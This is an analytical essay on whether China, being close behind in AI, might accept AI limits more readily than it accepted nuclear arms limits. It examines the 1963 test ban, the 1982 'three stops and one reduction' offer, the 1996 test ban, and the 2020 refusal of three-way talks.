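# China's incentives to accept limits on AI, compared with nuclear arms control

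## The question and the terms it needs

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and has never joined a treaty that limits the size of its arsenal. Chinese officials usually explain this by pointing to the much larger American and Russian arsenals. China's position did not change at the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026, where Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin affirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders gave no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on cuts. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for artificial intelligence (AI) were good.

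In AI, China is much closer to the leader. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the country is eight months behind the United States. That makes China a near-peer, a state close enough to the leader to plausibly catch up. The size of the gap depends on the measure, since McGuire also expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026.

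If China refused nuclear limits because it was far behind, should we expect it to be more willing to accept limits on AI, where it is close behind? We should expect this only if being far behind was the real reason China refused. The answer also depends on the kind of limit, because some limits hurt a state that is catching up and others help it.

### Arms control and the kinds of limit

Arms control means agreed restraint between rivals on the numbers, types, testing or use of weapons. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) attributes the most widely used definition to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 treated arms control as an extension of military strategy. They argued that enemies still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of arming, and limiting the violence if war comes. Their definition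 does not require fewer weapons or equal numbers of them.

China's record on arms control depends on how broadly the term is defined. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, finds that China has historically placed more value on declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while the United States has prioritised numerical limits and detailed verification. China's main offering is no first use, its pledge since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. China has mostly stayed outside arms control as narrowly defined, but under Gallagher's broad definition it has championed several forms that the United States would not accept.

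Four kinds of limit recur in the nuclear and AI cases. The table shows how each would apply to two hypothetical rivals, a leader with 1,000 weapons and a follower with 100, and gives a possible AI counterpart.

| Kind of limit | Effect on the two arsenals | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: each side stays at its present level | 1,000 and 100; the gap stays at 900 | Neither side trains a model more capable than its own current best |
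| Equal ceiling: the same maximum for both, here 500 | The leader scraps 500; the follower may add 400 | Neither side trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Proportional cut: both reduce by the same share, here half | 500 and 50; the leader still has ten times as many | Each side shuts down half of its AI data centres |
| Rule of conduct: a commitment about behaviour that caps no capability | Both arsenals stay as they are | A human, and never an AI system, decides on any use of nuclear weapons |

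In 2024, the United States and China agreed on the rule of conduct in the last row. The other AI entries are hypothetical examples.

Parity, proportional cuts and a freeze have all proved hard to agree on between unequal nuclear powers. Zhao (2020), in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation*, judged that Beijing could accept parity but Washington could not. He thought proportional cuts and a Chinese freeze equally unpromising, because modest American reductions would do little for China's sense of vulnerability. That vulnerability comes mostly from non-nuclear systems, especially missile defences that might intercept the few Chinese missiles to survive a first strike. Zhao instead suggested an equal ceiling on a wider class of launchers, which would count China's many medium-range missiles together with America's long-range ones. The two countries were roughly level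 on that count, so which one is behind depends partly on which weapons the negotiators decide to include.

A limit that applies equally to all parties can also freeze an existing gap between them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every party to test. Wu (2025) points out in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that the United States had carried out 1,050 tests by then and China 45, so the ban held China's warhead design at a lower technical level. A joint halt to training advanced AI models could have a similar effect, because each side would keep what it had already learned. China still signed the treaty, which is a first reason to doubt that it refuses every limit that preserves a gap.

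### Verification, frontier models and compute

Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. It ranges from satellites and espionage, which need no cooperation, to inspectors inside the other side's facilities.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Capability is hard to measure from outside, so most proposals for checking an AI agreement rely on measuring compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that this is attractive because a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips in one installation, with matching power and cooling, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Compute is still an imperfect measure, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of it, and a model can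 gain new abilities without another training run by computing for longer when it answers.

Daley also separates a cap on capability from a weaker bargain he calls "warning". In his reference case, the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance and let monitors follow it, but both would remain free to go ahead. This deal would not directly preserve any gap between the leader and the follower, but it would still need monitoring and would reveal both sides' plans.

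### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the inferiority explanation, the reason Chinese officials give is the real one. China is waiting because an agreement made while it is far behind would lock in the gap. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office called on the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive" reductions, with all nuclear states joining the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that most observers think limits on capability are unrealistic while China's forces are so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. If this is the main reason, China's willingness should grow as the gap closes. It should be more willing to accept limits on AI, where it is less far behind, than on warheads,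 especially if the limit is an equal ceiling, but it should still resist a freeze.

Gallagher disputes the premise. In her account, past progress came when Chinese leaders believed that the other nuclear powers were moving towards Chinese ideas about security, not because China had caught up with the United States in some capability. Those powers repeatedly disappointed Chinese hopes of such a shift.

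McGuire predicts the opposite. He argues that China will accept no serious limit on AI so long as it believes it can catch up, because any limit might stop it just short of that goal. If the American lead were wide and growing, he thinks China would negotiate to get even modest constraints on US models. On this view, China is least likely to agree when it is nearly level with the United States. The argument has some force for a freeze, because a state loses most from a freeze when it is about to catch up. It has less force for an equal ceiling set at or above the leader's present position, which would let the follower finish catching up. The nuclear record also gives McGuire little support. China was far behind for decades, and throughout that time it asked for American cuts without offering to limit its own forces.

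The secrecy explanation is that inspections can harm a small nuclear force more than a large one. A small force survives an attack largely because the attacker cannot find all of it, and inspectors may learn where its missiles are. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) reports that Chinese analysts feared greater transparency would undermine their deterrent. Zhao adds two worries about verification that he considers genuine: that the more technologically advanced party could cheat undetected, and that inspections would be a cover for spying.

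Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the underlying problem into a formal model. One state might arm in secret while another watches it. If the first state admits no inspectors, a deal between them can hold only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side, the temptation to cheat, is the chance λ that a secret effort to arm succeeds, multiplied by the gain from success (W, the value of a conflict once armed, less V, the state's payoff if the deal collapses), minus the cost k of the effort. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. S is the two states' total gain from the deal, which is the most the watching state could offer as a reward and then withdraw. The cheating state loses S if its effort succeeds and so becomes visible, or if the effort fails but the other side's intelligence detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts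 the future.

If satellites or spies can see the weapon well enough, τ is high and inspectors are unnecessary. When τ is low, inspection can raise it, but may also reveal weaknesses that leave the inspected state worse off in a war. If that damage is severe, no amount of openness will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own.

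For AI, the prediction is that China should accept limits more readily when they need no inspection. It should accept rules of conduct first and caps on compute last, whatever the size of the gap. Daley writes that a monitor might need chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training workload to confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold. The same information would show how fast a country can mobilise its computing and which sites do national-security work. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are more pessimistic. They expect military AI to look the same as civilian AI and to spread through both economies and armed forces, and nearly every past attempt to control technologies with both traits has failed. They see more promise in agreements about behaviour.

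Two facts complicate the link between secrecy and weakness. The Soviet Union built an arsenal to rival America's but still preferred disarmament first and inspection "later, if ever", as the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* puts it. The entry attributes the American preference for inspection to an open society with fewer secrets. A closed political system may therefore resist inspectors even when its arsenal matches its rival's. China, however, accepts a good deal of inspection where the secrets matter less. The State Council Information Office counts 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites.

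The third explanation is distrust and linkage. Distrust means that Chinese leaders see arms control talks as a contest in which the stronger side protects its lead. Hiim and Trøan cite the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text that calls arms control a "struggle". The suspicion has some basis, since states do negotiate for advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and advantage at once.

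Linkage means that China ties talks on weapons to other disputes, either because it will not cooperate with a hostile partner or because it wants something in return for taking part. Zhao thought that Chinese leaders could not let themselves be seen starting talks under American pressure. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers a more stable and respectful relationship necessary for progress in *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* In AI, the obvious dispute is over US export controls, which restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. McGuire believes that Beijing treats dialogues on AI safety chiefly as a way to obtain that technology.

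If distrust and linkage explain the refusals, progress toward limits on AI should depend on the disputes over chips and Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. It should quicken when the United States relaxes its chip controls or reassures China about Taiwan, and stall when it does the opposite. The capability gap should make little difference. Distrust alone would keep China wary of binding limits even when relations are good, whereas linkage leaves more room for a bargain, provided that the United States is willing to make concessions.

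These explanations overlap, and more than one may be true. As China's missiles became more numerous and mobile, both its inferiority and its need to hide exact numbers shrank, so the growth of the arsenal alone can't easily separate the two causes. China's responses to particular proposals are better evidence. If secrecy is the obstacle, China should tolerate a freeze that satellites could check but reject an equal ceiling with intrusive inspection. If inferiority is the obstacle, it should reject the freeze but tolerate the equal ceiling once it is close to the leader. A hotline or a notice of missile launches locks in no gap and needs no inspectors, so refusing one points towards distrust. Wu says that China has been persistently reluctant to discuss such measures with the United States, although it has a launch-notification agreement with Russia.

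### The questions for each case

The same six questions make the nuclear and AI cases comparable:

- Where did China stand? The answer needs a measure, such as warheads, completed tests, the quality of models or the supply of chips, and a direction, since a follower that is gaining has different interests from one that is falling back.
- What would the limit have fixed in place? A freeze and an equal ceiling can carry the same title and have opposite effects on the side that is behind.
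- Who wrote it? Distrust should weigh most heavily on terms that the United States drafted alone or with the Soviet Union, and less on terms that China proposed.
- How would the parties have checked it? The secrecy explanation stands or falls on whether China treated limits that needed inspectors differently from limits that did not.
- What did the other side offer China? American cuts, restraint on missile defence, access to chips and a seat among the rule-makers are all possible payments, and in some cases there was none.
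- What did China do? It could sign, refuse, delay, or observe the terms without signing. Each of these is better evidence of its incentives than a speech in favour of the principle.

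## China's rejection of the 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was the first major nuclear agreement that China refused to join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled its text on 25 July 1963 and signed it in Moscow on 5 August. They promised not to explode nuclear devices in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The three had been discussing a ban on all tests since 1958 but could not agree on how to verify one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, so they left underground tests out. Explosions in the open air are much easier to detect from abroad than underground ones, so the parties could check the narrower ban with their own instruments, without inspectors.

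The exemption for underground tests applied to every state, but it helped most those that had already tested in the atmosphere, because they knew their weapons worked and could keep refining them underground. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased after the treaty. A newcomer that joined would have had to contain and measure its first explosion underground, with no earlier results to guide it. The United States saw this difficulty as an advantage. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, writes that President Kennedy pursued limits on testing partly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since a new nuclear state could hardly develop powerful missile warheads without tests.

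### China's position in 1963

Mao Zedong authorised a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union agreed to help in 1957 but began to withdraw its help in June 1959. By then it had not delivered the sample atomic bomb it had promised or any key component of a planned plutonium plant, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a study of declassified American records. China continued alone, and its plant at Lanzhou produced the first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964.

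When the three powers signed the treaty, China had no bomb and no fuel for one, but it was only 14 months from its first test. In October 1963 Foreign Minister Chen Yi publicly played down how close it was, telling Japanese reporters that a test was still "several years" away, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China*. By August 1964 American satellites had photographed a tower and instruments at Lop Nur, the test site in China's western desert. The treaty prohibited explosions on towers, so if China had signed, it would have had to give up the test or delay it and move it underground.

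### The statement of 31 July and the counter-proposal

The Chinese government rejected the treaty on 31 July, before the signing ceremony. *Agreement to Disagree* (1963), published in Taiwan Review, a Taipei magazine hostile to Beijing, quotes the main charges. The government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It argued that the treaty separated an end to testing from the abolition of nuclear weapons, and so made it legal for three states to go on manufacturing, stockpiling and using them. It accused those states of wanting to consolidate a monopoly and bind the hands of the countries they threatened, and said it was "unthinkable" for China to take part.

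Premier Zhou Enlai made the argument more fully to visiting Kenyan politicians on 5 September (*Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation*, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1963). He said the three powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they already had the essential data. He counted three American underground tests in the month since the signing. He also complained that Washington could still pass nuclear data to its allies, while countries that signed would lose the right to have nuclear weapons and still face nuclear threats.

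Zhou overstated the last point, since the treaty restricted testing but not possession. His point about the data was stronger, because the three powers had already gotten most of what they needed from the kind of test they were giving up, and they were asking China to give it up before it had conducted one.

The government paired its refusal with a proposal, which Zhou sent to every head of government on 2 August. Peking Review (1963) printed the text. All countries, nuclear or not, would promise to stop making, testing, stockpiling and using nuclear weapons, and would destroy those that existed. A world conference of government leaders would discuss this goal and four measures to be taken first:

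- closing all military bases on foreign soil and bringing home any nuclear weapons kept abroad;
- creating nuclear-weapon-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific, with the last to include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan;
- ending all trade in nuclear weapons and in the data needed to make them;
- ending all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

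In the terms used for the other cases, this proposal was an equal ceiling of zero. The United States and the Soviet Union would have given up large arsenals, and the United States also its worldwide network of bases, while China would have given up a programme that had not yet produced a weapon. The terms would still have bound China, because the ban on testing was among the first measures and would have stopped its own test. But the proposal contained no means of verification, the issue that had defeated the earlier talks on a full test ban.

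The statement was also part of China's quarrel with the Soviet Union. Talks between the two Communist parties had collapsed on 20 July, and the CIA's *Bloc Survey* (1963) describes the statement as the climax of an increasingly bitter exchange, in which Beijing accused Moscow of betraying the socialist countries. The Soviet government replied publicly that China did not need its own bomb. On 20 August it argued that making two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy and solve nothing, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*.

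### American soundings in Moscow

China accused the United States and the Soviet Union of colluding to keep it from getting the bomb. The US State Department dismissed the charge in mid-August as "another propaganda attempt", according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The documents that Burr and Richelson collected show that the charge was half right, since Kennedy had sought Soviet help against the Chinese programme but Soviet leaders had refused.

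Kennedy told the National Security Council in January 1963 that the "primary purpose" of the test ban talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. The next day Averell Harriman, who would lead the American delegation in Moscow, wrote to him that the United States and the Soviet Union could together force China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how to get China to sign a test ban. In April the Chiefs listed options ranging from diplomatic pressure and sabotage to a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought open force was unrealistic if the United States acted alone, and they doubted that Moscow would join in.

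McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised the subject in May with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who would not discuss it and complained instead about American plans for a NATO nuclear force that would give West Germany a role. On 15 July Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said he could not isolate Beijing while France also rejected the test ban, and he expected a nuclear-armed China to become "more restrained".

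American planning continued without Soviet help. On 31 July, the day of the Chinese statement, a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear facilities with conventional weapons. In September, American officials and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, discussed sending commandos against the sites. The Joint Chiefs completed their plan in December. On 15 September 1964, President Johnson approved a recommendation not to attack without provocation. His advisers wanted to approach Moscow again, but Dobrynin turned Bundy down a second time ten days later.

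How close Kennedy came to ordering an attack is uncertain. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson show that there was planning, but some of the records needed to establish intent are missing or still secret. This uncertainty matters less for whether China had reason to be suspicious, because Kennedy did see the test ban as a tool against China, and officials working on the treaty discussed using force to make China comply with it.

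Chinese leaders could not have read these documents, but public evidence supported the same conclusion. Kennedy told a press conference on 1 August 1963 that he would like to take steps to make a nuclear China less likely. That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop claimed in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to prevent a Chinese bomb by whatever means necessary. Moscow had rejected military action, but a declassified American paper held by the National Security Archive noted that Soviet officials were now arguing publicly, for the first time, against China acquiring nuclear weapons.

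### The first test and the pledges made with it

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, repeated that the test ban was a fraud and said that American threats had forced China to develop the bomb. It said China aimed to break the nuclear monopoly and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It said of the nuclear powers, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," and argued that once their opponents also had the bomb, nuclear threats would lose their force and abolition would become more likely.

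China then promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It also renewed its call for a world summit on abolishing them. As a new first step, it proposed that the nuclear powers, and countries about to become nuclear powers, agree not to use the weapons against each other, against countries without them or against nuclear-free zones.

The 1963 proposal included an end to all tests among the first measures to be taken. By 1964, when China had tested one device and had many more tests to carry out, the first step no longer included a test ban. The 1964 statement acknowledged the "good wishes" of people who wanted all testing to stop, then argued that the American monopoly was the greater danger. An agreement not to use nuclear weapons would have restricted only their use, leaving China free to keep testing and building them.

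No first use also suited a country with a very small arsenal. A year before the pledge, Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, concluded that China was "exceedingly unlikely" to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland came under serious attack, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. The pledge therefore mostly ruled out actions that would have been suicidal anyway. China did give up the option of threatening nuclear use if it were losing a conventional war on its own soil. It kept the pledge after its forces grew, and was still promoting it in its Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024).

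China had itself proposed a mutual promise of no first use of nuclear weapons, but it would not give up testing to get one. In June 1966, according to NZPA's *Limited Test Ban*, the *People's Daily* reported that an American ambassador had asked whether China would consider such a promise in connection with the test ban. The newspaper called this another fraud and said China would not join the treaty under any circumstances.

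### Principle or cover

China rejected a partial limit written by states with more advanced nuclear programs and proposed a universal limit instead. It combined the same two positions in its later conditions for joining nuclear cuts, and critics of its proposals for global AI governance since 2023 may see both positions in those proposals too. The episode can be interpreted in two ways.

The first explanation is that China meant what it said. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* presents the letter of 1963 and the pledge of 1964 as parts of one consistent position in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons. In its statement on the day of the first test, the Chinese government added that China would keep strengthening its defences until nuclear weapons were abolished. A state can consistently prefer a world without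 nuclear weapons and still prefer having its own to being threatened by those of other states.

The second reading is that the proposal was cover for a programme China would not stop. Sinha (1964), an Indian foreign ministry official, made this case within months in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, arguing that China made such radical demands to discredit the treaty and, since no one would meet them, to justify its own bomb. India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and was not a neutral observer, but Sinha's best evidence comes from Chinese sources. In a letter of June 1963, the Chinese Communist Party described disarmament proposals as a way to "expose and combat" imperialist arms expansion. The party accepted that pressure might force some agreement on disarmament, but called it an illusion that imperialists would lay down their arms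 of their own accord. In October, Chen Yi told the Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power", a motive that other countries' nuclear disarmament would not obviously satisfy.

The timing favours the second reading. Mao approved the bomb eight years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused his decision, and China did not pause any part of the programme to wait for replies to Zhou's letter. Refusing a popular treaty also threatened to isolate China, and proposing something more ambitious let it present the signatories as the obstacle to disarmament. Chinese leaders might still have accepted abolition if the superpowers had agreed to it. But their terms made agreement so unlikely that they never had to decide, so the proposal is weak evidence of what China would have signed.

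### The case questions

| Question | The test ban of 1963 |
|---|---|
| Where did China stand? | No bomb, but gaining; 14 months from a first test |
| What would the limit have fixed in place? | The lead of states that had already tested in the atmosphere |
| Who wrote it? | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain |
| How would the parties have checked it? | With their own instruments; no inspectors |
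| What did the other side offer China? | No known offer in 1963; in 1966, a possible mutual promise of no first use |
| What did China do? | Refused, proposed abolition, then tested |

China's rejection of the test ban does not support the secrecy explanation. The treaty required no inspections, and Chinese officials attacked what it still allowed the superpowers to do rather than anything it might reveal about China.

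China's nuclear inferiority and its distrust of the countries that wrote the treaty could both explain its refusal, and the case of France helps to separate them. France was an American ally, but it also refused the treaty. It had begun testing only in 1960 and, like China, was trying to catch up. That suggests a latecomer had reason to refuse even without China's hostility to the countries behind the treaty. Distrust probably made China's refusal angrier and more absolute, as its response to the American approach in 1966 indicates.

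China's later conduct suggests that inferiority does not fully explain its rejection of the 1963 ban. When China signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, it had still carried out far fewer tests than the United States, but by then it had its own tested weapons. Its willingness to accept a limit may therefore depend less on how close it is to the leader than on whether it has finished the work it considers essential.

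## China's conditions for joining nuclear cuts, 1982–2020

In 1982 China set its first concrete conditions for limiting its nuclear arsenal. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to cut theirs by half first, whereas its 1963 proposal had asked every country to give up nuclear weapons together. The two arsenals have since shrunk by far more than half, but China has still not joined the cuts.

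China made the offer as it returned to nuclear diplomacy after a decade on the sidelines. The Conversation's *Why China joined the nuclear weapons club* describes this return as part of a wider attempt to "join the world" under Deng Xiaoping. Nonproarchive's *China and Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) summarises a more sceptical Cold War assessment that Beijing wanted respectability and some influence over the superpowers' talks, but that its underlying aim was still to keep its freedom to expand its nuclear forces.

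### The offer of 1982

Foreign Minister Huang Hua presented the offer on 11 June 1982, at the UN General Assembly's second special session on disarmament. According to the official record, the United Nations' *8th Plenary Meeting* (1982), he proposed three steps on nuclear weapons:

1. All nuclear states would agree not to use the weapons. Until they did, each would promise never to use them first and never to use them against countries that had none.
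2. The United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, and would cut every type of weapon and delivery system by half.
3. The other nuclear states, including China, would then also stop testing, improving and manufacturing, and would reduce their arsenals on an agreed scale.

The plan became known as "three stops and one reduction". *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* points out that this name leaves out the first step, which repeated what China had asked for in 1964.

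Huang gave no figure for China's own cut, saying only that it would follow "a reasonable proportion and procedure", which the parties would have to negotiate. His promise to stop building nuclear weapons was more definite. At the same meeting, the Philippine delegate put the superpowers' arsenals at around 50,000 warheads. Halving that total would have left them with roughly 12,500 each, while China had a few hundred at most. China was therefore offering to halt its own programme while each superpower still had dozens of times as many weapons.

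This is hard to reconcile with the inferiority explanation, which predicts that a state far behind will refuse to lock in the gap. Chinese leaders may have been content with a small arsenal. They may also have been sure that nobody would accept the offer, since Huang told the Assembly that the superpowers were "not at all sincere about disarmament". Huang understood that a freeze keeps the weaker side behind, and said that the party ahead "would seek to freeze the status quo and maintain its superiority", while the party behind tries to catch up. He was talking about the two superpowers, but the same logic applied to China.

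Huang also called for "strict and effective international verification", with sanctions for violators. China's 1963 proposal had contained no means of verification. The demand placed little burden on China in 1982, because its plan required the superpowers to disarm, and presumably admit inspectors, before China did.

### How the condition changed

The superpowers began to cut their arsenals in 1987, when they agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 1991 they agreed to reduce their long-range weapons. As the cuts went on, Chinese officials stopped asking for cuts of 50 percent.

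| Year | What the largest nuclear powers had to do | What China would do in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and cut them by half | Stop testing, improving and making them, and reduce its arsenal on an agreed scale |
| 2012 | Continue "drastic reductions" that were verifiable and irreversible | Join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe" |
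| 2020 | The United States comes down to China's level | Join negotiations at once |

The 2012 wording comes from a statement by Chinese diplomat Cheng Jingye, quoted in The Moscow Times (2012). He did not say how large a "drastic" reduction had to be or who would decide that conditions were ripe. In a later statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also gave no figure. It said the two countries with the largest arsenals, which hold 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, should "take the lead".

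China also came to offer less in return. In 1982 it offered to stop building weapons once the superpowers had met its condition. By 2012 it was offering only to join negotiations, where it could still have rejected any limit on its forces. Meanwhile, its condition changed from cuts of a fixed size to cuts of an undefined size and then, in 2020, to equality.

### Whether China moved the condition

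By 2020 the United States and Russia had about 6,000 warheads each, including retired ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. Their combined total was about three-quarters lower than the 50,000 that the Philippine delegate cited in 1982. Both countries had also stopped nuclear test explosions in the early 1990s, so they had met China's demands on numbers and on testing.

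The superpowers both kept improving their weapons, so China could argue that they never met the full condition of 1982. Huang had already complained in his speech that earlier agreements left them "plenty of room" to improve their arsenals. But in 2020 Chinese officials mainly cited the size of the remaining gap between those arsenals and China's.

That gap was still large, with the American arsenal about 20 times the size of China's, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. But it was smaller than the gap China had said it would accept. If the superpowers had done exactly what Huang asked, each would have kept about twice as many warheads as it had in 2020, and China would by then have stopped building.

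China can better defend its position by pointing to the weapons that a count of warheads leaves out. In 1982 a treaty strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Zhao writes that Beijing also fears American sensors in space, which could help find Chinese missiles before a first strike and guide interceptors towards any that survived. He says concern about American space capabilities is why China refused for two decades to give up the option of producing more material for bombs. Chinese leaders could reasonably have felt less secure in 2020, facing 6,000 American warheads and these newer systems, than in the 1980s, facing 12,500 warheads without them.

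This helps explain why China might have made its condition stricter, but not why the condition became so vague. A condition with no number is useful to a state that wants to keep its options open, because only that state can say when the others have met it. The charge that China moved the condition is therefore largely fair, though China may still have had a security reason for doing so.

### Two treaties China joined while far behind

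China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, dropping its long-standing objection to a treaty it considered discriminatory. The treaty, opened for signature in 1968, allows the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them for the time being and forbids all other members to acquire them. China was one of the five, so joining put no cap on its arsenal, but it had to promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

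A Chinese official recalled in an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016) that China still had reservations when it joined the NPT. He said it changed its position because "the trend was very clear", with the superpowers and their alliances reaching one agreement after another. This supports Gallagher's view that China cooperates when other powers seem to be moving in the direction it wants. China's decision to join is fairly weak evidence against the inferiority explanation, because the treaty gave China a privileged status and left it free to catch up.

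The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in September 1996, is a much stronger counter-example, because it preserved a very large gap in testing and allowed for inspectors. The United States had by then carried out about 23 tests for each Chinese one, a ratio slightly worse for China than the warhead ratio that China called an unfair basis for talks in 2020. The treaty also provides for a worldwide network of sensors and, once it is in force, for on-site inspections.

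China tested for as long as it could before signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Pacific Forum (2025) criticises it for refusing to join the other nuclear powers' testing moratorium in 1994 and for conducting two tests that disrupted the treaty talks. It argues that China proposed a no-first-use agreement that year to distract attention from the tests. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* presents the same proposal, a draft treaty of January 1994, as part of a consistent policy. It notes that China and Russia exchanged no-first-use pledges that September, and that China pressed President Clinton for a similar agreement in 1998. Clinton declined, but the United States and China agreed not to aim nuclear weapons at each other.

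Both accounts could be right, since China's proposal could have been both sincere and a convenient distraction. China held its last test in July 1996, less than two months before it signed the treaty, which suggests that it had already obtained the data it most needed. The ban therefore limited China less than the number of tests implies, but China has still had to maintain and modernise its warheads without testing them. By 2020 neither China nor the United States had ratified the treaty, although China had supported bringing it into force early in a 2011 defence white paper, which NTI lists in its chronology.

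China signed the test ban even though it was behind in nuclear weapons, so being behind was not enough to make it refuse a limit. But the ban restricted only the quality of warheads. China could still build as many warheads and missiles as it liked, which a treaty limiting arsenals would have prevented.

### The refusal of three-way talks, 2019–2020

From 2019 the Trump administration pressed China to join the United States and Russia in negotiating a treaty to limit all three countries' nuclear arsenals. The existing treaty, New START, bound only the United States and Russia and was due to expire in February 2021.

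The United States was concerned about China's missiles as well as its warheads. In August 2019 it left the INF Treaty, citing Russian violations. A commentary in The Japan Times (2020) explains that China's absence from the treaty also mattered to Washington, because about 95 percent of Chinese missiles had ranges that the treaty prohibited and could reach American forces in Japan and Guam. Extending the ban to China would have eliminated nearly its whole missile force, when the United States had no such missiles deployed.

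China quietly turned down the first American proposals. In doing so, it missed an opportunity to lead on arms control and to explain its comparatively restrained nuclear policy to the world, argued Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *China’s Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*.

When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American delegation placed Chinese flags in front of empty seats, and its leader, Marshall Billingslea, posted a photograph of them online. Two weeks later, Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, responded at a press briefing in Beijing that China would gladly join the talks within a day if Washington agreed to shrink its arsenal to the size of China's. According to the Associated Press (2020), he added, "But actually, we know that that's not going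 to happen."

The Washington Times (2020) reported the next day that the Trump administration welcomed China's apparent willingness to talk, but Fu had not meant his statement as an opening. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said the "huge disparity" left no fair basis for China to take part. He repeated that China would join if the United States came down to a "comparable" level, but he did not expect this soon, "maybe not in my lifetime".

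Fu also called the invitation a ploy to create a pretext for leaving New START, and said Washington's real purpose was to "have a free hand in seeking military superiority" (China Daily, 2020). His suspicion had some basis. Zhao, who supported arms control between the United States and China, wrote in October 2020 that Washington had been unable to offer concrete ideas that both sides could accept. In February 2021, under President Biden, the United States and Russia extended New START without China, which showed that the two largest nuclear powers could reach an agreement without Chinese participation. American officials did have a genuine reason to want China included, though, because its arsenal was about to grow quickly.

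Because no one proposed detailed terms, China never had to say which kind of limit it would accept. An equal ceiling at New START's level of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads would have let China expand its arsenal several times over, while a freeze would have kept it at about 300 warheads. The counting method also mattered. China reportedly stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so a count of deployed weapons would have included few Chinese warheads and left out thousands of American ones in storage. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the Arms Control Association that China should consider joining a treaty that counted total arsenals instead.

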